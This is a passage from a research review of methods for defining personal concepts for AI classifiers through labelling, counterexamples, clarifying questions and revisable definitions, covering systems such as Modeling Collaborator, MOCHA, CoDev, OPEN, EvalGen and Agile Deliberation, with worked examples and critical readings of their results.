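1. The language model, Google's PaLM 2, writes search queries for images that might belong and for near misses. It varies them to cover more cases.
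2. It breaks the concept into simple questions about an image. For "gourmet tuna", these include whether the image contains food and whether the food is a tuna steak.
3. A vision-language model, Google's PaLI-X, answers the questions for each image, and another version of it writes a detailed caption.
4. PaLM 2 reads the answers, the caption and the concept description, reasons step by step and labels the image.
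5. A small classifier trains on about 3,000 of these labels, with further rounds in which the system chooses and labels more images itself.

The person labels only 100 images, which are used to choose among six versions of the labelling procedure, not to train the classifier. The choice is needed because the full procedure can do worse than PaLI-X alone on simple concepts.

In the next table, the F1 columns show how well the automatic labels matched the owner's, and how well PaLI-X's answers matched them when it was simply asked whether an image showed the concept. The AUC PR columns compare classifiers trained on 600 owner labels with classifiers trained on about 3,000 automatic ones.

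| Concept | F1: PaLI-X | F1: Modeling Collaborator | AUC PR: owner labels | AUC PR: automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Healthy dish | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Stop sign | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Block tower | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Hand pointing | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Arts and crafts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Single sneaker | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
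| Astronaut | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| In-ear headphones | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Emergency service | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Hair coloring | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Pie chart | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Gourmet tuna | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Home fragrance | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The average F1 gain was small. On hair coloring, pie charts, gourmet tuna and home fragrance, precision and recall were identical to PaLI-X's, so the best of the six versions was presumably PaLI-X itself.

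For "healthy dish", PaLI-X had perfect recall but a precision of only 0.38, much like the later Gemini model that accepted nearly everything as healthy food. Modeling Collaborator raised precision to 0.84 but lowered recall to 0.61. These figures would give an F1 of 0.71, not the reported 0.61. Several other rows have similar mismatches, so the F1 gains are uncertain.

Toubal and colleagues conclude that the automatic labels produce classifiers about as good as the owner's labels do. The averages are close, but the owner's labels produced the better classifier for ten of the 14 concepts. On the hard concepts, both kinds of classifier averaged 0.60 with "hand pointing" included, while without it the average was 0.61 for the owner's labels and 0.56 for the automatic ones.

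The saving in human effort is also smaller than the reduction from about 2,000 labels to 100 that Toubal and colleagues describe, because the original system trained on 600. Still, a person who would accept a slightly worse classifier could save most of the work, and automatic labels worked better than the same number of crowd labels on the hard concepts. Modeling Collaborator and Agile Modeling both assume that the person's concept is settled from the start. Wang and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Agile Deliberation*, which builds on these systems.

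### Counterexamples that keep the pattern

More examples of the same kind won't correct a classifier that has learned the wrong pattern, but a counterexample might. For the classifier that labelled pictures "wolf" because of the snow, a counterexample would be a picture of a dog in the snow.

Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, built a tool called MOCHA that generates such counterexamples for text. Its classifier learns readable rules. For instance, after a person has labelled some restaurant reviews, it might assign "Breakfast was delicious" to the category "products" because the sentence contains "delicious" or "good". MOCHA then does the following:

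1. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes phrases that still match the rule but belong to another category. For "price", one such phrase is "good but overpriced".
2. It works a phrase into the original sentence with as few other changes as possible.
3. MOCHA keeps the new sentence only if it still matches the rule and the language model assigns it to the other category.
4. The person sees a batch of these sentences below the original, with unchanged words in gray, new words in black and the words that match the rule in color.
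5. The person accepts or changes the suggested labels, and the classifier learns new rules from them.

The design draws on variation theory, the idea that people learn a concept by seeing one feature change while the others stay the same. Someone who sees triangles in several orientations can work out that orientation doesn't matter. Likewise, if two sentences differ by a single phrase and the person labels them differently, that phrase must be the reason. The contrast helps the classifier and may also help the person notice a distinction they had never put into words.

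In the user study, 18 people each worked for 25 minutes with three versions of the tool. One generated counterexamples without using the rules, one used the rules, and one used the rules and highlighted the changes. People labelled about 85 items on average with highlighting and about 70 with either of the other versions. With highlighting, they also finished each batch faster and felt they had learned more about the data. Using the rules without highlighting made no difference to speed. Ratings of mental effort and ease of use did not differ significantly between the versions.

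The researchers also compared classifiers trained with and without the labelled counterexamples, scoring them against each participant's final labels. F1 rose for 16 of the 18 participants, from an average of 0.52 to 0.72. Precision rose from 0.63 to 0.87 and recall from 0.47 to 0.64. For the participant whose classifier was already the best, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.78.

However, the classifiers trained with counterexamples also had more labels, so the comparison shows that adding labelled counterexamples helped, but not that they helped more than the same number of ordinary examples would have. The best evidence of how counterexamples help comes from individual sessions. One participant noticed that the classifier had learned to label text that mentioned a sister as "fearful". They labelled counterexamples that mentioned a sister but expressed no fear, and the classifier eventually learned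 a rule based on words like "frighten" instead.

Some participants changed their own concepts too. One first defined "service" more narrowly, then decided that it should include comments about the staff. This helps if the new definition is closer to what the person would want on reflection, but it also makes their earlier labels out of date.

### Several people teaching one model

Khani and Ribeiro's system, CoDev, lets several people each teach a concept to the same model. In their work, a concept is a kind of input together with the right way to treat it, such as "religious words don't make a sentence positive or negative". The system trains a small local model on one person's concept and compares it with the global model that everyone shares. The loop has four steps:

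1. The person supplies a few labelled examples, and the local model learns from them.
2. A language model, GPT-3 in the original system, writes similar examples. The system steers it towards inputs on which the local and global models disagree.
3. The person labels some of these inputs and rejects any that fall outside the concept.
4. Both models learn from the new labels, and the loop continues until they stop disagreeing.

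When the two models disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be wrong, so every label corrects one of the models. Unlike uncertainty sampling, choosing inputs where the models disagree can find mistakes made with high confidence. A global model that gives a 98% probability that tempura is healthy would still disagree with a local model that has learned that fried food is unhealthy. If both models make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so CoDev also samples some inputs on which they agree.

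In one test, the starting examples came from a biased set of reviews, in which all those that mentioned battery life were positive and all those that mentioned skin were negative. Labelling 50 more examples from that set lowered accuracy on the full range of reviews from 82.6% to 80.7%, but labelling 50 examples chosen by CoDev raised it to 94.5%. A highly accurate model supplied the labels in place of a person, so the test shows how well CoDev chooses examples, not how well people label them.

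Teaching a model one concept can damage another it has already learned. Suppose Ann has taught a shared model that fried food is unhealthy, and Ben then teaches it that vegetable dishes are healthy. The model may start labelling tempura as healthy. After Ben finishes, CoDev compares the updated global model with Ann's local model, finds that they now label tempura differently, and requests more labels for such cases.

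Khani and Ribeiro compared CoDev with AdaTest, an earlier tool that Ribeiro had helped develop, on pairs of concepts likely to interfere. They looked at 50 sentences on which the model's answer changed after it learned the second concept. In the first pair, learning the new concept made 7 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right with CoDev, compared with 24 and 2 with AdaTest. In the second pair, the counts were 9 and 20 with CoDev, and 18 and 18 with AdaTest. CoDev started from AdaTest's examples and added more, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data.

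If Ben really thinks tempura is healthy, more data can't settle his disagreement with Ann. CoDev can reveal the disagreement, but Khani and Ribeiro offer no way to resolve it. Someone has to decide whose concept the shared model should follow, or give Ann and Ben separate models.

Labelling also stops working when people can't decide which label is right. In a pilot study with four users, the examples moved closer to the edge of each concept over five to seven rounds, until the users could no longer say how to label them. Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the model had learned the clear cases.

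### Whether a few labels still help current models

An AI that can follow written instructions may not need labelled examples. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people without programming experience built personal filters for YouTube comments. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling comments chosen by uncertainty sampling, writing keyword rules, and writing instructions for GPT-4. The written instructions generally produced the best filters, mainly because they caught more unwanted comments.

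Participants still found labelling easiest when they had a strong intuition but no clear definition. They found it hard to improve their written instructions, and performance often stopped rising within the first five minutes. Some then pasted misclassified comments into the instructions as examples.

However, a few examples may add little. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that putting three labelled examples in the prompt mostly did not help Llama models classify arguments, possibly because three examples can't represent such varied material. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compared language models that saw no labels with a specialised model that saw 16 labelled rows from a table. Across 32 datasets, the specialised model scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini, at 0.753 compared with 0.712, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

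With larger numbers of labels, results depend heavily on the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measured how many labels a trained classifier needed to overtake Jev, a model released in September 2026 that chooses among listed options without training on the task. A standard classifier needed 100 to 250 labels for hate speech, but 2,500 to 5,000 for one set of user requests. On another set of requests, it never clearly overtook Jev.

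Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, help explain the variation. They gave Jev the tasks from 24 research papers, and with no labels it matched or beat the papers' own methods on 12 of 46 test sets. It rarely did so when the original method had trained on the task's human labels. On 18 of the 34 test sets where it fell short, the main cause seemed to be a convention that the label's name didn't reveal. In one dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, even if the posts did not call for violence. (A language model drafted these explanations and one of the researchers checked them, so the count is approximate.)

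A personal definition of healthy food is also a convention that the name doesn't reveal, so labels should help there. With 500 training labels and a separate validation set, Šuppa and Kopčan closed a median of 72% of the gap to the papers' methods by rewriting Jev's questions and adjusting its probabilities, and 97% by fine-tuning an open language model. At the pace of the volunteers in Agile Modeling, labelling 500 images would take about 14 minutes.

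When the researchers added sentences that spelled out the conventions, scores rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 points for the full set of rewritten questions. An automated search had written these sentences from the labelled data, so someone who knew the conventions might have explained them better.

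## Asking people questions about what they mean

A person can explain in one sentence something that many labels would only suggest to an AI, but they have to think of writing it. Someone who asks for pictures of healthy food may not think about smoothies until an AI asks whether they count. Questions can bring out such details, but they take time and can change how carefully people check the result.

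### Why people leave things out

People often overestimate how much others already know. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) lists several biases behind this. The curse of knowledge makes it hard to reason as someone who knows less would, and the illusion of transparency leads speakers to think their intentions are more obvious than they are. A person who would never call fried food healthy may not realise that they need to say so.

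Other details are hard to put into words. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) notes that people often know what they want intuitively but struggle to express it, and that they prefer quick action to careful planning. People may also have no view until the issue comes up. *DimSteer* (2026) cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often form preferences in response to the options in front of them. Recognising an option is also easier than recalling it, so someone who wouldn't think to mention portion size may have an answer ready when asked.

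Even people who have all the details in front of them leave some out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat interface and did so only 34% of the time.

A missing detail matters more when one instruction covers many cases. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) points out that someone who wants a single answer can keep trying until one is satisfactory, but a developer's instruction has to work in many situations. The same is true of an instruction for sorting several thousand photographs.

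### Generative active task elicitation

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people about their preferences. They call this generative active task elicitation (GATE) because the model writes its own questions and adapts them to earlier answers. They tested three kinds of question, shown here with invented examples about food.

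| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Edge case for the person to judge | Is a spinach smoothie with two spoonfuls of honey healthy? |
| Yes-or-no question | Can fried food ever be healthy? |
| Open-ended question | What makes you decide that a meal is unhealthy? |

The 388 participants each worked in one of three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4. Others had up to five minutes to write a description of their preferences. In the article domain, two more groups labelled existing articles instead. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had written or labelled.

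The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 for a yes and 0.2 for a no. Li and colleagues measured, minute by minute, how much each method raised this score above what GPT-4 got without any input, so a method did better if it improved the predictions early.

Asking people questions predicted their choices better than written descriptions did in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, although the study was too small to establish the difference for moral judgments. In the article domain, GATE also predicted people's choices significantly better than labelling did, and open-ended questions did especially well. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and yes-or-no questions were among the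 easiest.

Each group had only about 20 to 30 people. The gains were smaller and less certain on a second measure, which was based only on whether GPT-4 ranked the cases people accepted above those they rejected, not on the exact probabilities.

The people who wrote descriptions were overconfident. In the article domain, they rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the email domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with their descriptions than with no input. This may have been chance, but some participants stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

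### Choosing the most useful question

GPT-4 chose its questions in that study without calculating which would be most useful. One way to make the calculation is expected information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility. Entropy is 0 bits when the system is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. If θ is the person's concept and y is an answer to question q, the expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

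EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

Suppose an AI is considering four versions of someone's concept of healthy food, with these invented probabilities.

| Can fried vegetables be healthy? | Can a very large portion be healthy? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.45 |
| No | No | 0.45 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.05 |

The entropy is 1.47 bits. The AI can ask about frying or about portions:

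- **Frying:** The AI is already 90% sure that the answer is no. Either answer leaves two equally likely versions, with an entropy of 1 bit. The expected gain is 1.47 − 1.00 = 0.47 bits.
- **Portions:** Both answers are equally likely. Either one leaves two versions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expected gain is 1.47 − 0.47 = 1.00 bit.

The portions question is therefore about twice as informative. This kind of score roughly matches human judgment. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a person compared 200 pairs of questions without seeing their scores and chose the question with the higher expected gain 76.5% of the time.

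The most useful question can differ from the most informative one. Suppose a collection has 600 pictures of fried vegetables and only 10 of very large portions. If the AI guesses that fried vegetables are unhealthy, it has a 10% chance of sorting all 600 pictures wrongly, an average of 60 mistakes. If it guesses about portions, it has a 50% chance of sorting all 10 wrongly, an average of 5 mistakes. The AI should ask about frying first, even though it is less certain about portions.

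*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the system's best expected result after hearing the answer minus its best expected result without asking. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that multiplies the entropy of the answer by the importance of the feature. If importance is measured by the number of pictures, frying scores 0.47 × 600 = 282 and portions score 1.00 × 10 = 10.

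### Combining the calculation with a language model

Expected information gain requires a list of possibilities and their probabilities, which nobody has for most everyday concepts. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used GPT-4 to supply the list and a separate statistical model to keep track of the probabilities. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person would rather read:

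1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The statistical model gives each feature a weight, which says how much the person likes or dislikes it. The weights start out uncertain, and the range of plausible values is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked as more important.
3. The model considers every comparison between two options with two features each, such as "science and travel" against "politics and sport". It picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain.
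4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The person chooses an option, and the model updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

To predict a choice, the model adds up the weights of each article's features to get a score:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the model gives an 88% chance that the person will prefer A. OPEN approximates its updates by tracking a sample of imaginary people with different weights.

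In the user study, groups of about 40 people answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of any other method tested. The comparisons it chose worked better than those GPT-4 chose, and its statistical model made better predictions from the same answers than GPT-4 did. Performance fell sharply when participants had to interpret the lists of features without GPT-4's wording.

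Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Someone may know that sugar matters more to them than portion size without knowing how much more, and a written description would probably leave that out too. But the study didn't test written descriptions, so while it shows that the calculation can improve a set of questions, it doesn't show that the questions work better than a plain prompt. It also covered only one domain.

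### Whether questions still beat a plain prompt

Research agents, which search for sources and write reports, still can't reliably fill in missing details without asking, even when they use newer models than GPT-4. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested several, including GPT-5.4 with tools. For a large share of queries, leaving out or obscuring a single key detail made the answers cover less of what the user needed.

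Wen and colleagues ran the most direct recent comparison between asking questions and plain prompting. They asked 128 people to create an image of their own choice, such as a logo or a dream interior, within 15 minutes. Half wrote and revised prompts as often as they liked. The other half wrote a first prompt and then answered multiple-choice questions illustrated with sample images, and the system wrote the final prompt. In one case, a 21-word request for a bedroom became a 160-word prompt that specified the flooring, lighting and furniture.

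People who answered questions rated how well the results matched their intentions at 21.8 out of 28, 19.8% higher than the other group's 18.2. The two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly. These are participants' own ratings, and the system also rewrote their prompts, which could have helped even without questions.

A test with simulated users suggests that asking questions helped more than rewriting the prompt, and that calculating the questions' value added little. On a set of professional design tasks, the average similarity between the generated and intended images was 0.47 with the original prompt, 0.51 after automatic rewriting, and 0.60 when a language model asked questions without calculating their value. With the calculation, it was 0.61. The uncertainty around these averages is large.

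M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They hid details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. The share of details it recovered rose from 28% to 78%. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the gain came from asking better questions.

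They then tested the model with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant described a photograph and answered questions for as long as they liked, and an image generator tried to recreate the photograph. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, but their first prompts still left out useful details. Images generated after the questions were closer to the photographs than images made from the first prompts, by an average of 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the untrained one, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The difference between the models shows that better questions help, but no group spent the extra time improving their own prompts.

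*DiscoverLLM* (2026) trained a model to help people work out what they want to write. In a study with 75 participants, 84% of those who used this model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of one person, but the trained model also saved time.

Wen and colleagues' study of image generation therefore still shows the advantage over a plain prompt, measured by how well people felt the result matched their intentions. None of these newer experiments repeats the 2023 comparison, in which a model predicted people's judgments of new cases from either their answers or their written descriptions.

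### Costs and side effects

Questions take time, and people soon stop answering them. In M R and colleagues' study, participants typically answered three questions per round, though they could answer up to 15 and expected a bonus for good results. A typical round took 7.1 minutes, including writing the first prompt. A person working at the pace of the volunteers in Agile Modeling could label about 240 photographs in that time.

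The number of questions also doesn't fully measure effort. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) had people judge the burden of an AI agent's questions by considering how readable and justified they were, as well as how frequent.

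The questioner also decides what the conversation covers. If none of OPEN's ten features captures what someone cares about, more questions about those features won't reveal it. One participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that GPT-4 seemed to have its own "agenda" when it asked open-ended questions. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from casual chats and did poorly on values that never came up. Participants compared the model's chart of their values with one based on a standard survey, without knowing which was which, and 75% preferred the survey's.

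Letting people add their own answers may not be enough to solve this. Wen and colleagues' system offered "Other" with every question, but people chose it only 4.6% of the time. The study can't show whether the options covered what most people wanted or typing an answer seemed like too much work.

Answering questions can also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed the answers. Each person saw one correct response and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive after the deadline.

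| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Responses where the person asked for a different option they preferred | 19% | 11% |

People who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They accepted more correct responses and more faulty ones, but were hardly better at telling them apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

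Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant chose at random for people it hadn't asked, which gave them more to object to. The difference in how often people named the fault was also not statistically significant. The stronger evidence is that people who answered questions named 23% of the faults in the part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 37% in the other part. They may have considered the first part settled because they had stated a preference and seen the assistant follow it. Similarly, someone who has just told an AI that creamy dressing is acceptable may overlook the fried chicken in the salad.

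Finally, people may make up answers to questions they have never considered. None of these studies tests this directly, but there is evidence that stated preferences can be unstable. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), participants answered pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off about values or morality in two ways. Their answers were consistent for only 33% of the pairs. Some pairs combined a choice with a rating, so part of the inconsistency may come from the difference in format.

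Li and colleagues looked for a related problem, that talking to the AI might change people's preferences. They found no sign of it when they compared the later judgments of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written descriptions. But they compared group averages, so they would have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

Unreliable answers also reduce the value of a question. In the healthy-food example, suppose the person's answer about portions has a one in four chance of differing from what they would decide when looking at pictures. The expected information gain from asking about portions then falls from 1.00 bit to 0.19, well below the 0.47 bits from a reliable answer about frying. A system that takes every answer at face value would still ask about portions first.

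## Revising a definition while the person's idea changes

People need some idea of what a good result is before they can judge an AI's work, but judging the work can change that idea. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. If a system asks people what they want only once, at the start, their answer may be out of date after they have looked at a few dozen results. Some newer systems therefore let people revise a written definition as they go.

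### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a tool for developers whose applications produce more text than anyone can read. EvalGen helps them build automatic tests of that text:

1. GPT-4 reads the application's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit. The developer can edit or delete these and add others.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate tests for each criterion. Some are short programs, and others are instructions for a language model acting as a judge.
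3. While the tests run, the developer marks individual outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the test that agrees best with the developer's marks.
5. A report card shows the tests' coverage, which is the share of bad outputs they reject, and their false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs they reject.

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human input. On product descriptions written by a language model, EvalGen's four tests caught 73% of the bad ones, while SPADE's nine tests caught 49%. Each set also rejected 39% of the good ones. On notes from medical calls, the two systems were equally accurate, but EvalGen needed three tests instead of five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and had already graded every output, so a developer new to the material might do less well.

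They then watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The practitioners were checking a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, but they couldn't do this in EvalGen without starting the process again. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two people started with the rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted the rule to require only that most of it be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike".

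Drift also made the marks less reliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, even though they no longer thought it was bad. When asked whether the final tests matched their marks, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues found that low ratings came mainly from participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

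They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and compare the situation to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings didn't answer. A 40-minute session is too short to test this. Someone sorting food photographs might stop finding new kinds of borderline dish after an afternoon.

### New insight or a reaction to the examples?

A person who changes a definition after seeing examples may have noticed something that matters to them. Or they may be reacting to the examples they happened to see, in which case other examples would have led to a different definition.

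Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, raise this doubt about their own results. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs to write criteria for a language model's answers to requests such as one for dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease. Participants wrote their first criteria after reading only the request, then revised them after seeing three answers. Five language models did the same.

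The dietitians wrote no criteria about how easy an answer should be to understand before they saw any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Some new criteria described features of the answers, such as a bulleted list of foods. The criteria from experts, ordinary users and language models also became more similar. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and does poorly on other data.

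Other changes look more like insight. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it, but would presumably have objected to it earlier if asked. People also didn't just copy what they read. After reading the same answers, a language model added a requirement to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wrote that the answer shouldn't use that term.

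Everyone saw the same three answers to each request, so the study can't show how much the criteria depended on those answers. A better test would give similar people different examples and check whether their final definitions agree on new cases.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs. This keeps a particular answer from influencing professional standards, but it is less useful for a personal concept, where the person may not think of creamy dressing until they see it. Another option is to choose examples that cover many kinds of borderline case.

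### How Agile Deliberation works

Agile Deliberation, which researchers at Google and the University of Washington released in December 2025, takes this second approach. Wang and colleagues based it on interviews with five professional content moderators and on 20 definitions that such experts had written. The moderators could easily draft a definition but struggled to find borderline images. Image search mostly gave them pictures that looked similar but were easy to classify. A good borderline case for "beautiful images" was an image of an industrial site that had become a park.

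The system begins by helping the person write a first definition:

1. The person gives the concept's name and a short description. If it combines several ideas, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro splits it into at most three. "People exercising", for example, becomes "people" and "exercise".
2. Gemini proposes sub-concepts and shows pictures of each. For "healthy food", these include healthy drinks and raw ingredients. The person includes, excludes or drops each one.
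3. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash uses the resulting definition as its instructions for classifying pictures.

The system then collects possible borderline cases. Gemini writes search queries such as "sweet fruit juice", and each query retrieves 50 to 100 pictures. The system removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by their visual features. Each round of revision has four steps:

1. The system chooses a group of pictures.
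2. It takes 25 pictures from the group, and Gemini writes a sentence about what makes each one ambiguous. The system selects at least five pictures whose sentences are close in meaning, so that the whole batch raises the same issue.
3. The person labels the batch and sees how the model classified each picture and why. If they disagree with the model, they explain briefly.
4. Gemini expands these comments into full reasons and writes five new versions of the definition. The system keeps the three that do best on the new batch, then chooses the one with the highest F1 on all the pictures labelled so far. The person can edit the result.

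Agile Modeling, the earlier labelling system, selected the images its classifier was least sure about. Wang and colleagues avoid selecting images this way because a model like Gemini may be confident about a picture people find ambiguous, or unsure about one they find easy. But their method can only find issues that Gemini's queries bring up. If no query retrieves pictures of very large portions, the person may never consider portion size.

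### Choosing which pictures to show

The system has to decide whether to keep showing a kind of picture that has been useful or try one it knows less about. Wang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each group of pictures is a machine, and the reward is how useful the group was, measured for example by the share of the model's errors that the person corrected. The rule is to choose the group with the highest value of

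average reward + β × √(log t / n)

Here t is the current round, n is the number of times the person has seen the group, and β sets how much the system favors exploration. The second term is a bonus for groups the person has rarely seen. The table gives an invented example for round 6, with β = 0.5.

| Group of pictures | Times shown | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salads with creamy dressing | 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
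| Sweet drinks | 1 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Plain fruit | 1 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The salads have been the most useful so far, but the system chooses sweet drinks because one batch is weak evidence of how useful sweet drinks are.

The paper's appendix gives a different formula for the same choice, with fixed weights:

score = 0.5 × mistake rate + 0.3 × comment rate + 0.15 × exploration value + 0.05 × spread of ratings

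The first term is the share of pictures in the group that the model got wrong, and the second is the share that the person commented on. The exploration value is higher when the person has seen few of the group's pictures, and the last term is higher when the person's ratings vary more. Both formulas favor groups where the model makes mistakes but also allow some exploration.

### "Healthy food" over three rounds

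In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first definition of "healthy food" includes prepared dishes made mainly from healthy ingredients, such as salads and grain bowls, and healthy drinks, such as smoothies and fresh juice. It excludes processed food such as pizza, mayonnaise and whipped cream, as well as raw ingredients and pictures where food isn't the main subject. A picture fits the definition if it matches at least one inclusion and no exclusions.

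This definition rejects any salad with mayonnaise, however little. The following rounds are invented, except for the point about a light drizzle, which is from the paper.

| Round | Borderline pictures | The person's comment | Change to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salads with creamy dressing | Too much cream here, but a light drizzle is fine | Exclude creamy sauces only if they cover much of the dish |
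| 2 | Sweet drinks | Juice is fine, but not with syrup | Exclude drinks with visible added sugar |
| 3 | Dishes of different sizes | This is far too much for one person | Depends on the F1 scores below |

In round 3, the person accepts two dishes of ordinary size and rejects three huge ones, including a salad piled with cheese. In the first two rounds, they accepted five of ten pictures, including two big green salads. Suppose these are the three finalists for the new definition:

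| Candidate rule | F1 on the new batch | F1 on all 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude very large portions | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Exclude very large portions, except salads | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Ignore portion size | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The first rule fits the new batch perfectly but rejects the two green salads from earlier rounds. The system chooses the second rule because it makes only one mistake, accepting the cheese-covered salad. A later round could correct that mistake.

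Checking each version against every earlier label stops a new sentence from undoing previous decisions unnoticed. But it assumes the person still agrees with those decisions. If they have become stricter about dressing since round 1, their old labels will favor a definition they no longer want. With so few labelled pictures, a version can also score best by chance.

### What the Agile Deliberation study found

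Nine people with no professional experience of content moderation took part in the study. Each had two sessions of about 90 minutes. In one session they used Agile Deliberation, and in the other they looked for borderline images with a search engine and rewrote the definition by hand. They spent about 45 minutes on the definition and then labelled 200 test images.

The two concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person worked on a different concept in each session, because someone who has already defined a concept can't start fresh with another tool, so only four or five people used each tool for each concept.

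The table shows the average F1 against the participants' own labels. "Automated decomposition" is Modeling Collaborator, which expands the definition without human feedback.

| Tool and concept | Initial description | Automated decomposition | After the person's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile Deliberation, "paid to play" | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Agile Deliberation, "healthy food" | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
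| Manual revision, "paid to play" | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
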